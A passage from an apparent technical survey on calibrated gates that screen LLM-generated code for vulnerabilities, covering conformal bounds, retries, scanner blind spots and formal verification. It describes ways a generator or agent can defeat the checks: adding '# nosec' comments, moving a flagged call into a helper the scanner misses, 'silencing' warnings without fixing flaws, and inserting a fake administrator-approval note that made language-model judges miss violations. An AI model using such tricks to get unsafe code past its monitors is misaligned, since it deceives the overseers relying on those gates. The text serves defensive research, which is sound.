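Uddin and colleagues use the fixed-order argument to justify a search in the opposite direction. Their gate decides, before either model runs, whether a simple model can replace an expensive one on a given input. It limits how often the simple model does unacceptably worse among the inputs it receives. The search starts with the most permissive threshold and stops at the first one that passes. Every threshold that exceeds the limit therefore gets its own chance to pass by luck, so the argument doesn't apply. Their claim that the search needs no correction looks mistaken, and the true confidence may be lower than the 90% they state.

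In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) apply the same search to language models and acknowledge that a more conservative version starts from the strictest gate. They defend their choice by showing that the observed failure rate fell in over 99% of steps as the gate became stricter. But even if the rate fell at every step, the search would still have extra chances to pass by luck. A team that copies the method for code should search from the strict end or apply the Bonferroni correction.

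Their experiment shows why a safety margin is necessary. The gate sent each question to either Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4, which cost about 24.5 times as much per question. A question sent to Mixtral counted as a failure if Mixtral got it wrong and GPT-4 got it right. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the limit on the failure rate was 30%. A threshold tuned until the observed rate on a validation set met the limit sent 59.6% of test questions to Mixtral, and 31.7% of those failed. The threshold based on the binomial bound sent only 36.7% to Mixtral, and 28.0% of those failed. On MMLU, a general knowledge test with a 20% limit, both methods stayed within the limit and sent over 90% of questions to Mixtral. These figures come from a single division of the data, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure how often each method exceeds the limit.

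### Limiting the share of wrong programs

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, ICML 2026) is the closest published example for generated code. Its system either returns a program or answers "I don't know", and it limits the fraction of returned programs that are wrong, known as the false discovery rate. If "wrong" meant "unsafe", this rate would be the unsafe share of accepted code.

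To label programs, they define code entailment, a term adapted from natural language research, where one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Here, a program counts as correct if it has at least a chosen probability of giving the expected output on a randomly generated test. The default is 65%, so a program can fail about a third of the tests and still count as correct.

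The tests come from fuzzing, which runs a program on many altered inputs, normally to make it crash. Jeong and colleagues instead use it to create tests. They fuzz the reference solution that comes with each programming problem and pair each input with the solution's output. For Python they use Atheris, a Google tool that changes inputs to reach code that earlier inputs missed. They collected at least 600 tests per problem without writing expected outputs by hand, though they did adapt the problems and solutions so that the fuzzer could run them.

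During calibration, the method adds tests until a binomial lower bound on the program's pass rate reaches 65%, or until it has used 150 tests. With the standard bound and the default error allowance of 5%, a program that passes its first seven tests qualifies, because a program with a pass rate below 65% would pass all seven less than 5% of the time. To account for incorrect labels, the method adds the same five percentage points to its bound on the share of wrong programs. The proof treats the number of tests as fixed in advance. If the procedure reused the tests that determined when it stopped, bad programs would get several chances to qualify, and five points might not be enough.

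The risk score is based on the average log-probability that the generator assigned to the program's tokens, and a higher average gives a better score. A binary search over the sorted calibration scores looks for the most permissive threshold that meets the target. Delta defaults to 10%, and the method divides it by the number of search steps. Strictly, this correction is too small, because the labels from earlier steps determine which threshold the search tries next. Testing a list of thresholds fixed in advance would avoid the problem. If the search can't reach the target, it reports the bound it did reach, and the theorem covers that bound.

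The main experiments use four sets of programming problems and repeat each test on 50 random splits, using 80% of the data for calibration. On APPS, the largest set, with 8,419 usable problems, 43.1% of GPT-4o's programs were wrong. With a 30% target for the error rate among accepted programs, the gate accepted 33.7% of all programs, and 22.4% of those accepted were wrong. Most of the gap between 22.4% and 30% comes from the five percentage points reserved for bad labels and the margin for sampling error. When GPT-4.1 wrote C++, Java and JavaScript, the error rates were similar and the gate accepted about half the programs. In Perl, where the model made more mistakes, the gate accepted 19%.

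Results for DeepSeek-R1, whose programs were wrong 23.4% of the time without a gate, show how much code a stricter target costs.

| Target for the wrong share | Measured wrong share | Programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

All these targets are far looser than a team would want for vulnerabilities, and the share of accepted programs already falls steeply at 15%.

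Some of the other targets are easy for any gate to meet. On MBPP and Mercury, two sets of Python problems, GPT-4o's error rate was below the target before gating, so the gate accepted over 99% of programs. HumanEval, with 163 usable problems, is more informative. GPT-4o was wrong 20.7% of the time, again below the 30% target, but the gate accepted only 16.4% of its programs, probably because the calibration set was small. With about 130 calibration problems and 27 errors, the upper bound is about 30%, but it has to be 25% or less to leave room for the five points. The search therefore moves to stricter thresholds, which accept fewer programs and so loosen the bound further.

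CodeLlama 13B could not reach the 30% target. The model's error rate is enough to explain this, though Jeong and colleagues attribute it to an uncalibrated score. Only about 7% of its programs on APPS passed at least 70% of the tests. By the ratio that Uddin and colleagues use, the gate would have to accept correct programs at roughly 30 times the rate it accepts wrong ones to meet the target.

The gate works better with a better score. In a separate experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score combined log-probability with the program's results on extra unit tests. With a 25% target, the gate reduced the share of wrong programs on MBPP problems from 49.1% to 14.5% and still accepted 57.6% of programs. With GPT-4o, a score based on the model's stated confidence did not reach a 20% target.

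The choice of label matters even more. When the label required a generated program to match the reference solution's text, nearly every program counted as wrong and the gate accepted almost none. The number of fuzzed tests mattered less than the paper suggests. A version limited to 21 tests per problem accepted 33.9% of GPT-4o's APPS programs with a 22.6% error rate, nearly the same as the full method. More tests do catch more errors when a program has to pass all of them. GPT-4o passed every original test on 51.5% of APPS problems, and adding the fuzzed tests lowered this to 48.3%.

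### Refusing a whole task

CodeRefuser, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, decides whether a model should attempt a task. A task counts as too hard if the chance that k randomly chosen programs are all wrong is above a set limit. By default, k is 3 and the limit is 20%. If 16 of 64 sampled programs are correct, the chance that three chosen at random are all wrong is 42%, so the model should refuse. At least 27 of the 64 must be correct for the model to go ahead.

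Nobody knows which programs are correct on a new task, so CodeRefuser measures agreement between programs. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests, and the method groups programs that give identical outputs on every test. If no group is large enough, the model refuses. Some generated tests contain invalid inputs, such as a negative position in the Fibonacci sequence, on which correct programs may behave differently, so the method removes tests that crash many programs or produce many different outputs.

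Zhou and colleagues tested CodeRefuser with four open models on HumanEval and MBPP. The share of refusals that were justified was, on average, 26.5 percentage points higher than with the best existing method. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on MBPP, CodeRefuser met the 20% limit by refusing about 30% of tasks, while a score based on token probabilities required refusing over 80%. Still, only about half of CodeRefuser's refusals for this model on MBPP were justified.

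CodeRefuser limits the share of all tasks that are both admitted and fail, because it counts each refused task as having zero risk and averages over all tasks. This guarantee is weaker than a limit on the share of admitted tasks that fail. A gate that refused 80% of tasks and failed on every task it admitted would have an average risk of 20% and meet a 20% limit. Zhou and colleagues also state the guarantee as though it applied to each new task separately, but the Learn Then Test theorem they cite only bounds the average.

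### From functional errors to vulnerabilities

Neither code study measures security. To use their methods for security, a team would first have to replace the label with one from an exploit test, a scanner or a human review. Fuzzing a reference solution would help only if the solution was secure and the inputs included attacks. Even then, a program that passes 65% of tests could not count as safe, because an attacker needs only one input that works. The allowance for incorrect labels would also need a different basis, because a binomial bound describes how often a program fails on randomly drawn inputs, and attackers choose their inputs deliberately.

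The scores would need to change too. Log-probability is higher for familiar code, and insecure code can be familiar. Agreement between programs can also be high when the code is insecure. In the Java importer described earlier, the safe and unsafe ways of calling the YAML library behave identically on ordinary archives, so CodeRefuser would put them in the same group. If all 64 programs used the unsafe default, agreement would be perfect and CodeRefuser would not refuse.

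CodeRefuser's measure of difficulty is also wrong for security. One good program among three is useful if the user can find it by running the code. But a vulnerability is usually invisible in ordinary use, so the user might choose any of the three. A task with 27 safe programs out of 64 would meet the default limit, yet a program chosen at random from the 64 would be unsafe 58% of the time. A security version would have to set k to 1 or evaluate the program the user receives.

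Suitable calibration data is scarce. CWEval has attack tests, but the figures from the Bochum study imply only 119 tasks. A hundred programs written for the same task are not independent, so they can't replace programs from a hundred different tasks. With one program per task, if a gate accepted all 119 programs and none were unsafe, it could be certified to have an unsafe share of at most 2.5% at 95% confidence. If it accepted only a third of them and none were unsafe, the bound would be about 7%.

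### What the bound costs

Supporters of the false-acceptance limit can reply that bounding the unsafe share takes more data and has to be redone more often. Only accepted programs count towards the bound. If a gate accepts 32% of programs, as in the running example, a team needs about 940 programs to get the 299 accepted ones required for a 1% limit, and all 299 must be safe. Even if the true unsafe share were 0.5%, the chance of that would be only 22%. The team also can't fill the calibration set with known vulnerable programs, as it can for a false-acceptance limit, because the mix of safe and unsafe code has to match what the generator writes. When that mix changes, the team has to calibrate again.

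Labelling takes less work than those figures suggest. Once the candidate thresholds are fixed, the team only has to label the programs that the most permissive threshold accepts. The other 640 or so in this example need no exploit tests or human review.

A false-acceptance limit also puts a rough cap on the unsafe share without estimating how often the generator writes unsafe code. If the gate accepts at most 5% of unsafe programs, it can accept no more than 50 unsafe programs out of 1,000, even if all 1,000 are unsafe. If it accepts 320 of the 1,000, the unsafe share is at most about 16%. The cap is the false-acceptance limit divided by the fraction of all programs accepted. It requires the 5% limit to hold for the gate in use, so the team should set the threshold with the high-confidence version of the rank rule. The team can track the acceptance rate without labelling anything. If that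 rate falls to 10%, the cap rises to 50% and is of little use.

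## The case for a guarantee that does not depend on the generator

So far, the gate has judged one program per prompt. In practice, a coding agent usually tries again after a rejection, and a user can sample ten programs and keep whichever one passes. If the generator gets many attempts, a limit on the error for each program may be a poor guide to the safety of the code that a team ends up with. The fullest version of this objection is in a theoretical control engineering paper. It has no experiments and doesn't discuss code, but its reasoning applies to any gate that allows retries.

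### What retries do to a 5% limit

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a controller that proposes actions for a machine and a gate that tests each proposal against noisy measurements. The test has a 5% chance of admitting any given unsafe action. The controller submits one unsafe action after another and executes the first one that the gate admits. If the gate's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of k unsafe actions is

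1 − 0.95^k

which is 40% for 10 actions and 92% for 50. This happens even if nobody is trying to defeat the gate.

Dependence between the errors can raise or lower the chance that the gate admits at least one unsafe action. In the worst case the errors never coincide, so each attempt adds five percentage points and the chance is k × alpha, or 50% after 10 attempts and 100% after 20. If the gate instead admits either all the unsafe actions or none of them, the chance stays at 5% however many times the controller tries.

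When one model attempts the same prompt repeatedly, its errors probably fall somewhere between independent and fully dependent. If Kimi-K3 called the YAML library with its default settings in all ten attempts, and the scanner missed that call every time, ten attempts would be no worse than one. Switching models may not make the errors independent either. Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026) point out in *CopRoute* that models with similar training data or architecture may fail on the same questions.

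The 40% figure is too pessimistic for most generators because Wan and colleagues' controller never proposes a safe action. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for attempts that mix good and bad answers. Under this formula, the chance of ending up with unsafe code is the chance that the gate accepts at least one attempt, multiplied by the unsafe share of accepted code. Suppose 40% of programs are unsafe, and the gate accepts 5% of the unsafe ones and half of the safe ones. It then accepts 32% of attempts, and 6.25% of the accepted programs are unsafe. The chance of putting unsafe code into the project is 2% with one attempt and 6.1% with ten, and it cannot exceed 6.25% with any number of attempts.

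That calculation assumes that every prompt is equally difficult. If the generator instead always writes safe code for 60% of prompts and always writes unsafe code for the other 40%, the figures for single attempts stay the same. With ten attempts and independent errors, however, the gate accepts a program for nearly all of the easy prompts and for 40% of the difficult ones. Unsafe code gets through on 16% of all prompts, and the unsafe share of accepted code rises from 6.25% to 21%. A team that has measured only single attempts can't tell which case applies.

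*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) measured a related effect on school mathematics problems. It set a threshold using one answer per problem, then applied that threshold to the best-scoring of up to 32 answers. For one small Qwen model with a 10% target, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 0.87 times the target with one answer to 1.52 times with 32. Two of the other three main combinations of model and score also exceeded their targets, and the last stayed at about 0.7 times its target. The evidence is thin because these figures come only from the data splits in which the method could set a threshold, which were at most 14% of the splits for any combination.

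Balaji then selected the calibration answers the same way, taking the best-scoring one for each problem, which restores the guarantee. But with 32 answers per problem, three of the four combinations accepted an average of 0.5% of answers or less. The fourth accepted 22%, because choosing by score had reduced that model's errors below the target.

Retries can also help an unsafe program pass even when its code doesn't change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that a pipeline that reruns its checks until they pass will select programs that passed by luck. This happens when a language-model reviewer's ratings vary from run to run, or when a gate draws a new random number to break ties each time. Averaging a fixed number of ratings is fine if the team calibrates on the same average.

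### A limit on everything the gate would admit

Wan and colleagues propose judging a gate by the whole set of actions it would admit at a given moment. The gate fails if that set contains even one unsafe action, whether or not the controller proposes it. They call a gate setwise sound if the probability of such a failure is at most alpha. They prove that setwise soundness is necessary and sufficient for a limit on executing unsafe proposals that holds for every generator.

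Limiting the chance that the admitted set contains an unsafe action is sufficient to limit the chance of unsafe execution, because the controller can execute only actions in that set. It is also necessary if the limit must hold for every generator. A generator that can see the set and knows which actions are unsafe could propose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. With this generator, the chance of unsafe execution equals the chance that the set contains an unsafe action.

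The word "necessary" applies only to what the gate admits. Wan and colleagues don't claim that a system needs setwise soundness to avoid harm. A project might accept a vulnerable function and still be safe because no other code ever calls it.

The result also requires that the generator cannot bypass the gate, as an agent could if it had permission to push code directly to the main branch. The generator's own claims must not relax the check either. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that waives the test when the generator reports high confidence. Code gates are vulnerable to this because the generator writes the text that the scanner reads. For instance, Bandit by default ignores warnings on a line with the comment `# nosec`, so a generator could suppress a warning by adding the comment.

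A gate based on a risk score almost certainly can't meet the condition for all possible programs. It admits every program that scores below the threshold, and any practical scanner gives a low score to at least one vulnerable program. A generator that searches for long enough could find such a program. Calibration limits how often these programs turn up in code from the generator that the team tested, but it doesn't remove them from the admitted set. Wan and colleagues likewise point out that conformal methods calibrated on one system's behaviour do not by themselves cover every generator.

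They also prove that missing information has a price that no gate can avoid. Suppose a program reads a settings file, and is safe if only administrators can edit the file but unsafe if any user can upload one. The gate has to decide without being told which is the case. Let alpha be its chance of accepting the program in the unsafe setting, beta its chance of rejecting it in the safe setting, and delta the total variation distance between what the gate observes in the two settings, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Then

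alpha + beta + delta ≥ 1.

If the gate sees the same thing whether the program is safe or unsafe in its setting, a 5% limit on unsafe acceptance also limits safe acceptance to 5%. With a delta of 0.3, the gate can accept the program up to 35% of the time when it is safe. More computation won't help unless it gives the gate more information about the setting.

### One threshold for a pool of candidates

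A team can meet the setwise condition for a smaller set, the programs that the generator has already written for one prompt. Suppose the generator writes ten programs per prompt without seeing any verdicts. The team records one score for each of the n calibration prompts, which is the lowest risk score among that prompt's unsafe programs, or infinity if there are none. It then applies the rank rule to these n scores, taking the k-th lowest as the threshold, and the gate admits every program that scores below it.

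For example, a pool whose unsafe candidates score 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80 has a prompt-level score of 0.35, whatever the scores of its seven safe candidates. At a threshold of 0.30, the gate admits none of the unsafe candidates, and at 0.50 it admits one.

A new prompt also has an unknown prompt-level score, and the gate admits an unsafe candidate exactly when that score is below the threshold. If the new prompt and its pool are exchangeable with the calibration ones, the probability of this is at most alpha, by the usual rank argument. When the gate admits no unsafe candidate, every admitted program is safe, so the user can pick the shortest, the fastest, or the one with the lowest risk score. Even an attacker who knew which candidates were vulnerable could not raise the chance of an unsafe choice above alpha. The team doesn't need to know how strongly the errors depend on each other, because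 the calibration pools contain the same dependence.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of gates for agents that use tools such as email and payments, uses the same construction for whole sessions. *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* (2026) also assigns each ranked pool one score, which is infinite if no candidate qualifies. It does so for the opposite purpose, to return a list long enough to include an acceptable item.

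This threshold limits the share of all prompts for which the gate admits something unsafe, which is the pool version of the joint unsafe acceptance rate. If the team leaves out the prompts with an infinite score, the threshold instead limits the pool version of the false acceptance rate, which applies only to prompts with at least one unsafe candidate.

Sampling more candidates gives the user more chances of a safe program, but each candidate may have to pass a stricter threshold. If all ten candidates in a pool are unsafe and their scores are independent, a 5% limit for the pool allows the gate to accept only about 0.5% of individual unsafe programs. With 50 candidates, it can accept only about 0.1%. If the candidates in a pool always receive the same score, it can still accept 5%.

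Calibration for a 5% limit takes at least 19 prompts, which could mean 190 labels at ten candidates each. The team can usually label fewer by sorting the candidates from all the calibration prompts by risk score, labelling from the lowest up, and stopping when k different prompts have produced an unsafe candidate. The score of the last candidate labelled is the threshold. With 399 prompts and a 5% limit, k is 20, and the team will probably stop long before it has labelled all 3,990 candidates.

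### Generators that revise after a rejection

The pool proof does not cover an agent that reads a rejection and changes its code, because its later programs depend on the earlier verdicts. Suppose the scanner flags the YAML call in Kimi-K3's importer. The agent could switch to the safe constructor, or it could move the call into a helper function that the scanner doesn't follow, which lowers the score but leaves the vulnerability in place. If the agent never saw a rejection while writing the calibration programs, the pools would contain no programs of this second kind.

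Ray proves that records of an agent working without a gate aren't enough to determine how it will behave with one. The proof uses two agents that behave identically as long as nothing blocks them, so a team can't tell them apart using logs from before it installed the gate. After a block, one agent stops proposing violations and the other proposes a new violation.

Ray also ran 389 agent tasks with and without a gate. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 tasks and only with it in 5. Ray attributes those 5 to how blocking changed what the agent did next.

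For the guarantee to cover an agent that revises its code after a rejection, the team has to run the same revision loop during calibration. The loop requires a verdict on each attempt, but the threshold for those verdicts isn't set until calibration is finished. The team can instead reject every attempt during calibration, whatever its score, until the agent reaches its retry limit. The prompt-level score is then the lowest risk score among all the unsafe programs the agent wrote for that prompt.

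In practice, the loop stops at the first acceptance. The agent could also have submitted every program before that point in a run where all programs were rejected, so the pool proof still applies. The feedback must be the same in both cases and not depend on the threshold. The team must also enforce the retry limit, because a user who starts again with the same prompt gets a new set of attempts.

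This covers one agent with one kind of feedback, so the team has to run the loop again if it replaces the model. A gate that satisfied Wan and colleagues' condition for every generator would not need recalibrating. The new model would affect only how often the gate rejects proposals.

### Dividing the risk over many steps

An agent may also make dozens of changes in a session, each of which can introduce a vulnerability. Ray's simplest method divides the tolerated risk for the session by the number of steps. With a 5% limit and 20 steps, the gate's chance of allowing a violation must be at most 0.25% at each step. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, so the risk for the session stays within 5% even if the errors are dependent.

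Smaller limits need more calibration data:

| Steps in a session | Limit per step for a 5% total | Unsafe programs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 199 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 399 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1,999 |

The 399 unsafe programs in the running example are just enough for 20 steps, but k is then only 1, which makes the gate very strict. Calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the 5% limit across steps. The team takes the lowest score among the violations in each session and applies the rank rule to those scores. This requires at least 19 fully labelled sessions for a 5% limit, and they must be exchangeable with future sessions.

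Adding up the risks works only if the limit for each step still holds given what happened in earlier steps. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper from the company Bud Ecosystem, notes that a good average error rate on a fixed test set does not establish this.

Small error rates also accumulate when an agent assembles a program from separately checked parts. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) gives a formula for components that each have a contract, meaning a written requirement. Suppose 40% of the proposed components violate their contracts, and the checker accepts 5% of the violating components and all of the correct ones. About 3.2% of the accepted components violate their contracts. If a program uses 20 accepted components and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 satisfy their contracts is 52%.

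Ray's experiments tested tool-using agents rather than generated code, but they show that strict limits can block most ordinary tasks. Ray had 23 language-model judges score 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. Each calibration could use only half of the attack goals, which was too few for a 5% limit, so every judge's gate blocked everything. With a 10% limit, the gate based on Google's Gemma-2-9B let through 1% of the attack goals and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

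In a separate test over 949 sessions, one gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more permissive gate blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected task completion, but 30 attacks still succeeded, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

### Attackers who change what the judge reads

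Calibration on ordinary violations does not cover an attacker who alters the judge's input text. Ray considers a limited attacker, for example one who can insert up to a fixed number of tokens without changing the action. In a code gate, the attacker could insert comments, which affect a language-model reviewer but not the running program.

Suppose the team has shown that no such change can raise the gate's chance of missing a violation by more than a margin m, at any threshold. It can then calibrate each step to

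(limit for the session / number of steps) − m

and the original limit holds again. If this target is zero or less, the gate has to block everything.

The difficult part is proving that m is small enough. Ray inserted into the judges' input a 16-token note that claimed administrator approval. At a fixed threshold, 8 of the 11 judges tested then missed 20 to 60 percentage points more of the violations. Ray's correction needs a margin that holds at every threshold, and for these judges it would apparently have to be at least 20 points. That margin alone would exceed a 5% limit, even for a single step. A code gate could block this route by removing comments before scoring, but names and text strings in the program could carry the same message.

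### What a proof covers

Formal verification can meet Wan and colleagues' condition for every generator. The gate accepts a program only with a proof that it has a stated property. If the proof checker is sound, every accepted program has that property for every possible input. Retries do not weaken this guarantee, because every attempt needs a valid proof. The team needs no calibration set and can change the model without redoing the safety argument.

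The proof covers only the written specification. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) states that "Verification presupposes a specification." Even if somebody proved that Kimi-K3's importer reads every well-formed archive correctly, the importer could still be open to attack. To exclude the vulnerability, the specification would have to state something like "no uploaded file can make the program construct a class outside this list". A proof of that statement would cover every file an attacker could upload, which no set of tests can do, but it would not rule out other weaknesses. It would also depend on assumptions about the library and the machine. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proofs come with documented assumptions.

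Vibe coding usually starts from a prompt, without a formal specification, so someone has to write one or approve one that a model wrote. The position paper *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that this makes the developer the weak point unless the whole process is automatic. People who habitually accept every change are unlikely to examine a specification carefully. One of the paper's examples, Astrogator, asks the user to confirm a formal query written in fairly natural language, then compares the generated code with it. On 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, Astrogator flagged 92% of the incorrect programs and verified 83% of the correct ones, so developers would have to deal with the remaining correct programs themselves.

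A general verifier can't avoid some loss of this kind. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program, so an automatic verifier that never accepts a bad program must leave some good ones unproved. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is secure. Specifications can be hard to check too. Ray shows that if a policy language allows two counters that can both increase and decrease, no algorithm can always tell whether a policy written in it rules out anything at all. Simpler rules, such as a spending cap for each recipient, can still be checked.

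Livshits is also sceptical of scanners and AI reviewers, because serious vulnerabilities often depend on a rare chain of conditions, and an attacker with a better or newer model may find a vulnerability that the defender's check missed. The same criticism applies to calibrated gates, because their labels come from such checks.

Livshits prefers to build hard constraints into code generation, such as a bounds check on every array access or sanitisation of every string that goes into a web page. These constraints act as small specifications that experts can write once for many programs, so users don't have to write one for each prompt. A team can combine them with a calibrated gate by giving an infinite risk score to any program that breaks a hard rule, and the conformal proof still holds. If the checker for the hard rules is sound, retries can't get a program that breaks one accepted. Only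 the statistical limit applies to the remaining weaknesses.

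## Whether the label "unsafe" captures real weaknesses

The gate's limit covers only weaknesses that the labelling procedure detects, so its usefulness depends on how many the procedure misses. Studies of generated code often label it with a static analyser because this takes little effort. When researchers compared analysers with human reviewers, attack tests or a language-model judge, the analysers missed between 6% and 96% of the insecure code, depending mostly on the tasks.

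### What missed flaws do to the bound

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 programs are truly unsafe, and the scanner that supplies the labels flags 200 of them and no safe programs. The team calibrates with an alpha of 5%, and the gate accepts 10 of the 200 flagged programs. It also accepts 160 of the 200 the scanner missed, because they look much like safe code. It therefore accepts 170 of the 400 unsafe programs, or 42.5%. The stated bound still holds, and the team can't detect the problem from its data, because the 160 programs are labelled safe.

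In general, the true false acceptance rate is

r × f + (1 − r) × g

where r is the share of unsafe programs that the scanner recognises, f is the share of those that the gate accepts, and g is the share of the missed ones that it accepts. Calibration limits f but not g. If the team knows nothing about g, it has to allow for the gate accepting every missed program, so it can't claim a limit below 1 − r. A scanner that recognises half of all unsafe code can't by itself support any limit below 50%.

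For the joint unsafe acceptance rate, the corresponding inequality is

true joint rate ≤ alpha + P(the program is unsafe, unrecognised and accepted).

In the example, the scanner recognises 1% of all programs as unsafe but they are still accepted, and another 16% are unsafe programs that the scanner misses and that are also accepted, so the true joint rate is 17%. A smaller alpha lowers the threshold, which may also reject some of the programs the scanner misses, but we can't tell how many from the scanner's labels.

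If the missed flaws are a random selection of all flaws, f and g are equal and the 5% limit applies to all unsafe code. They are also equal when the risk score is random. The limit can fail when the score is especially good at predicting the scanner's verdicts. In the extreme case, the same scanner supplies both the score and the label, and the gate accepts only programs without warnings. It then accepts none of the 200 unsafe programs the scanner recognised and all 200 it missed, so the true rate is 50%. A different source of scores, such as a reviewing language model, may rate some of the missed programs as high risk, but the team needs better labels to find out.

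False alarms matter less for safety because a reasonable score would usually rank them as less suspicious than truly unsafe programs. They would then take up the lowest places in the sorted list and push the threshold down, so the gate would reject more safe code than it needs to. With a poor score, however, the gate could accept too much unsafe code. Suppose the scanner marks 400 programs as unsafe, but half of them are actually safe. If the gate accepts 20 of the 400, all 20 could be truly unsafe, and the acceptance rate for unsafe programs would be 10% (20 of 200) instead of 5%.

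### How much static analysers miss

The worked example is close to the findings of *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026). Reviewers examined 1,080 programs that GPT-4o wrote for 108 tasks, each designed around one type of weakness, and found that weakness in 39% of the programs. Semgrep marked 40% of the programs as vulnerable, close to the reviewers' 39%, but it recognised only 54% of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of the programs it marked were secure. CodeQL recognised 34% of the vulnerable programs. If the team marks a program as unsafe whenever either tool does, the figures imply that it recognises only about 58%, because CodeQL mostly finds what Semgrep finds.

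The share of insecure programs that scanners flag varies greatly with the tasks. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three models and compared the warnings with an independent check. On SecEvalPlus, which has security tests for each task, the scanners flagged between 4.2% and 5.6% of the insecure programs. On *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of web back ends that runs real exploits against the server, they flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On RiskyPy, they flagged 80% to 94% of the programs that a language-model judge considered insecure, but RiskyPy's designers had kept only tasks on which one of these scanners flagged a model's solution.

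The table applies the acceptance rates from the worked example to these figures. The 80% acceptance rate for missed programs is an assumption, and a gate with a more independent score could accept far fewer of them.

| Programs | Scanner used for the labels | Unsafe programs recognised | True false acceptance rate if f is 5% and g is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Firouzi and Ghafari | Semgrep | 54% | 40% |
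| GPT-4o, Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 34% | 55% |
| DeepSeek on RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues | Semgrep and Bandit | 94% | 10% |
| DeepSeek on BaxBench, Lunghi and colleagues | Semgrep and Bandit | 32% | 56% |
| DeepSeek on SecEvalPlus, Lunghi and colleagues | Semgrep and Bandit | 4% | 77% |

Under the joint limit, a scanner that misses most insecure code can lead the gate to accept every program. DeepSeek wrote 347 working programs for SecEvalPlus over three runs, and 215 of them failed a security test. The scanners flagged only 12. If a team calibrated on these scanner labels with an alpha of 5%, conformal risk control would let the gate accept all 347 programs, because (12 + 1)/348 is 3.7%. The 5% guarantee would be valid for the scanner labels, but 62% of the accepted code would be insecure. The false-acceptance rule fails more safely here. It needs at least 19 programs marked unsafe,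 so with only 12 it rejects everything.

A warning can also be unrelated to real danger. Among DeepSeek's working applications on *BaxBench*, attackers could exploit 38.6% of the flagged ones and 41.0% overall. The most frequent warning is for a server that listens on every network address, which the task explicitly requires. A team that calibrated on these labels would limit how often the gate accepts servers that meet the task's requirements.

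Scanners also disagree. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, ran three on the same programs, written by a Qwen model with extra security training. CodeQL marked about 1% as insecure, Bandit 25% and Bearer 35%, so "at most 5% unsafe" would mean something different with each tool. CodeQL passed one program that ran a user-supplied shell script without checking it for malicious commands. When Dai and colleagues checked 44 programs by hand, they found that the static analysers had missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 of them. Two language models used as detectors, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, had a false positive rate of nearly 50%. One of them flagged a program for leaking sensitive information through its logs, although the program did no logging. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) likewise found that different kinds of check detect largely different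 classes of violation.

Researchers who rely on CodeQL usually know its limitations. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) defends it as a scalable and reproducible way to compare many programs under the same rules, but describes the result as a proxy, not a guarantee of security. The paper uses 41 CodeQL rules, some written for its particular test scenarios, and adds a manual inspection of 40 outputs and a second benchmark that includes another scanner. This defence is reasonable for ranking models, because a scanner that misses half the flaws in both models' code may still rank them correctly. A gate needs the actual rate of unsafe code, and the same scanner's estimate of that rate would be wrong by a factor of two or more.

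### Warnings that disappear while the flaw remains

Many coding agents now run a scanner themselves and revise the code until the scanner reports nothing. Lunghi and colleagues tested one such method, Steering, which runs Semgrep after each new line. When a warning appears, Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and had no warnings from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and was secure according to the judge rose much less, from 52.5% to 64.4%. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share that worked and had no warnings rose from 19.2% to 44.3%, while the share that worked and was judged secure fell slightly, from 34.7% to 30.6%. Across four scanner-guided methods and three models, the number of working programs without warnings increased significantly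 in all 12 comparisons, but security as measured by the judge improved significantly in only 2.

Much of this gap comes from false alarms. Between 39% and 52% of the flagged working programs were already secure, so clearing their warnings couldn't make them safer. In 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases on RiskyPy, however, the warning disappeared and the program worked but was still insecure. Lunghi and colleagues call these warnings "silenced". These figures are upper limits on how often the flagged flaw remained after its warning disappeared, because they include programs in which that flaw was fixed and an unrelated one remained.

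Silenced warnings are a problem for a team that uses the same scanner to label its calibration set. Suppose the agent in the worked example silences 100 of the 200 recognised flaws without fixing any. The scanner now recognises only 100 unsafe programs. The gate accepts 5 of these and 240 (80%) of the 300 that the scanner misses. The measured joint rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, while the true false acceptance rate rises from 42.5% to 61%. If an agent can see a scanner's warnings, the team should use something else to label the agent's code.

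### Code that is secure because it doesn't work

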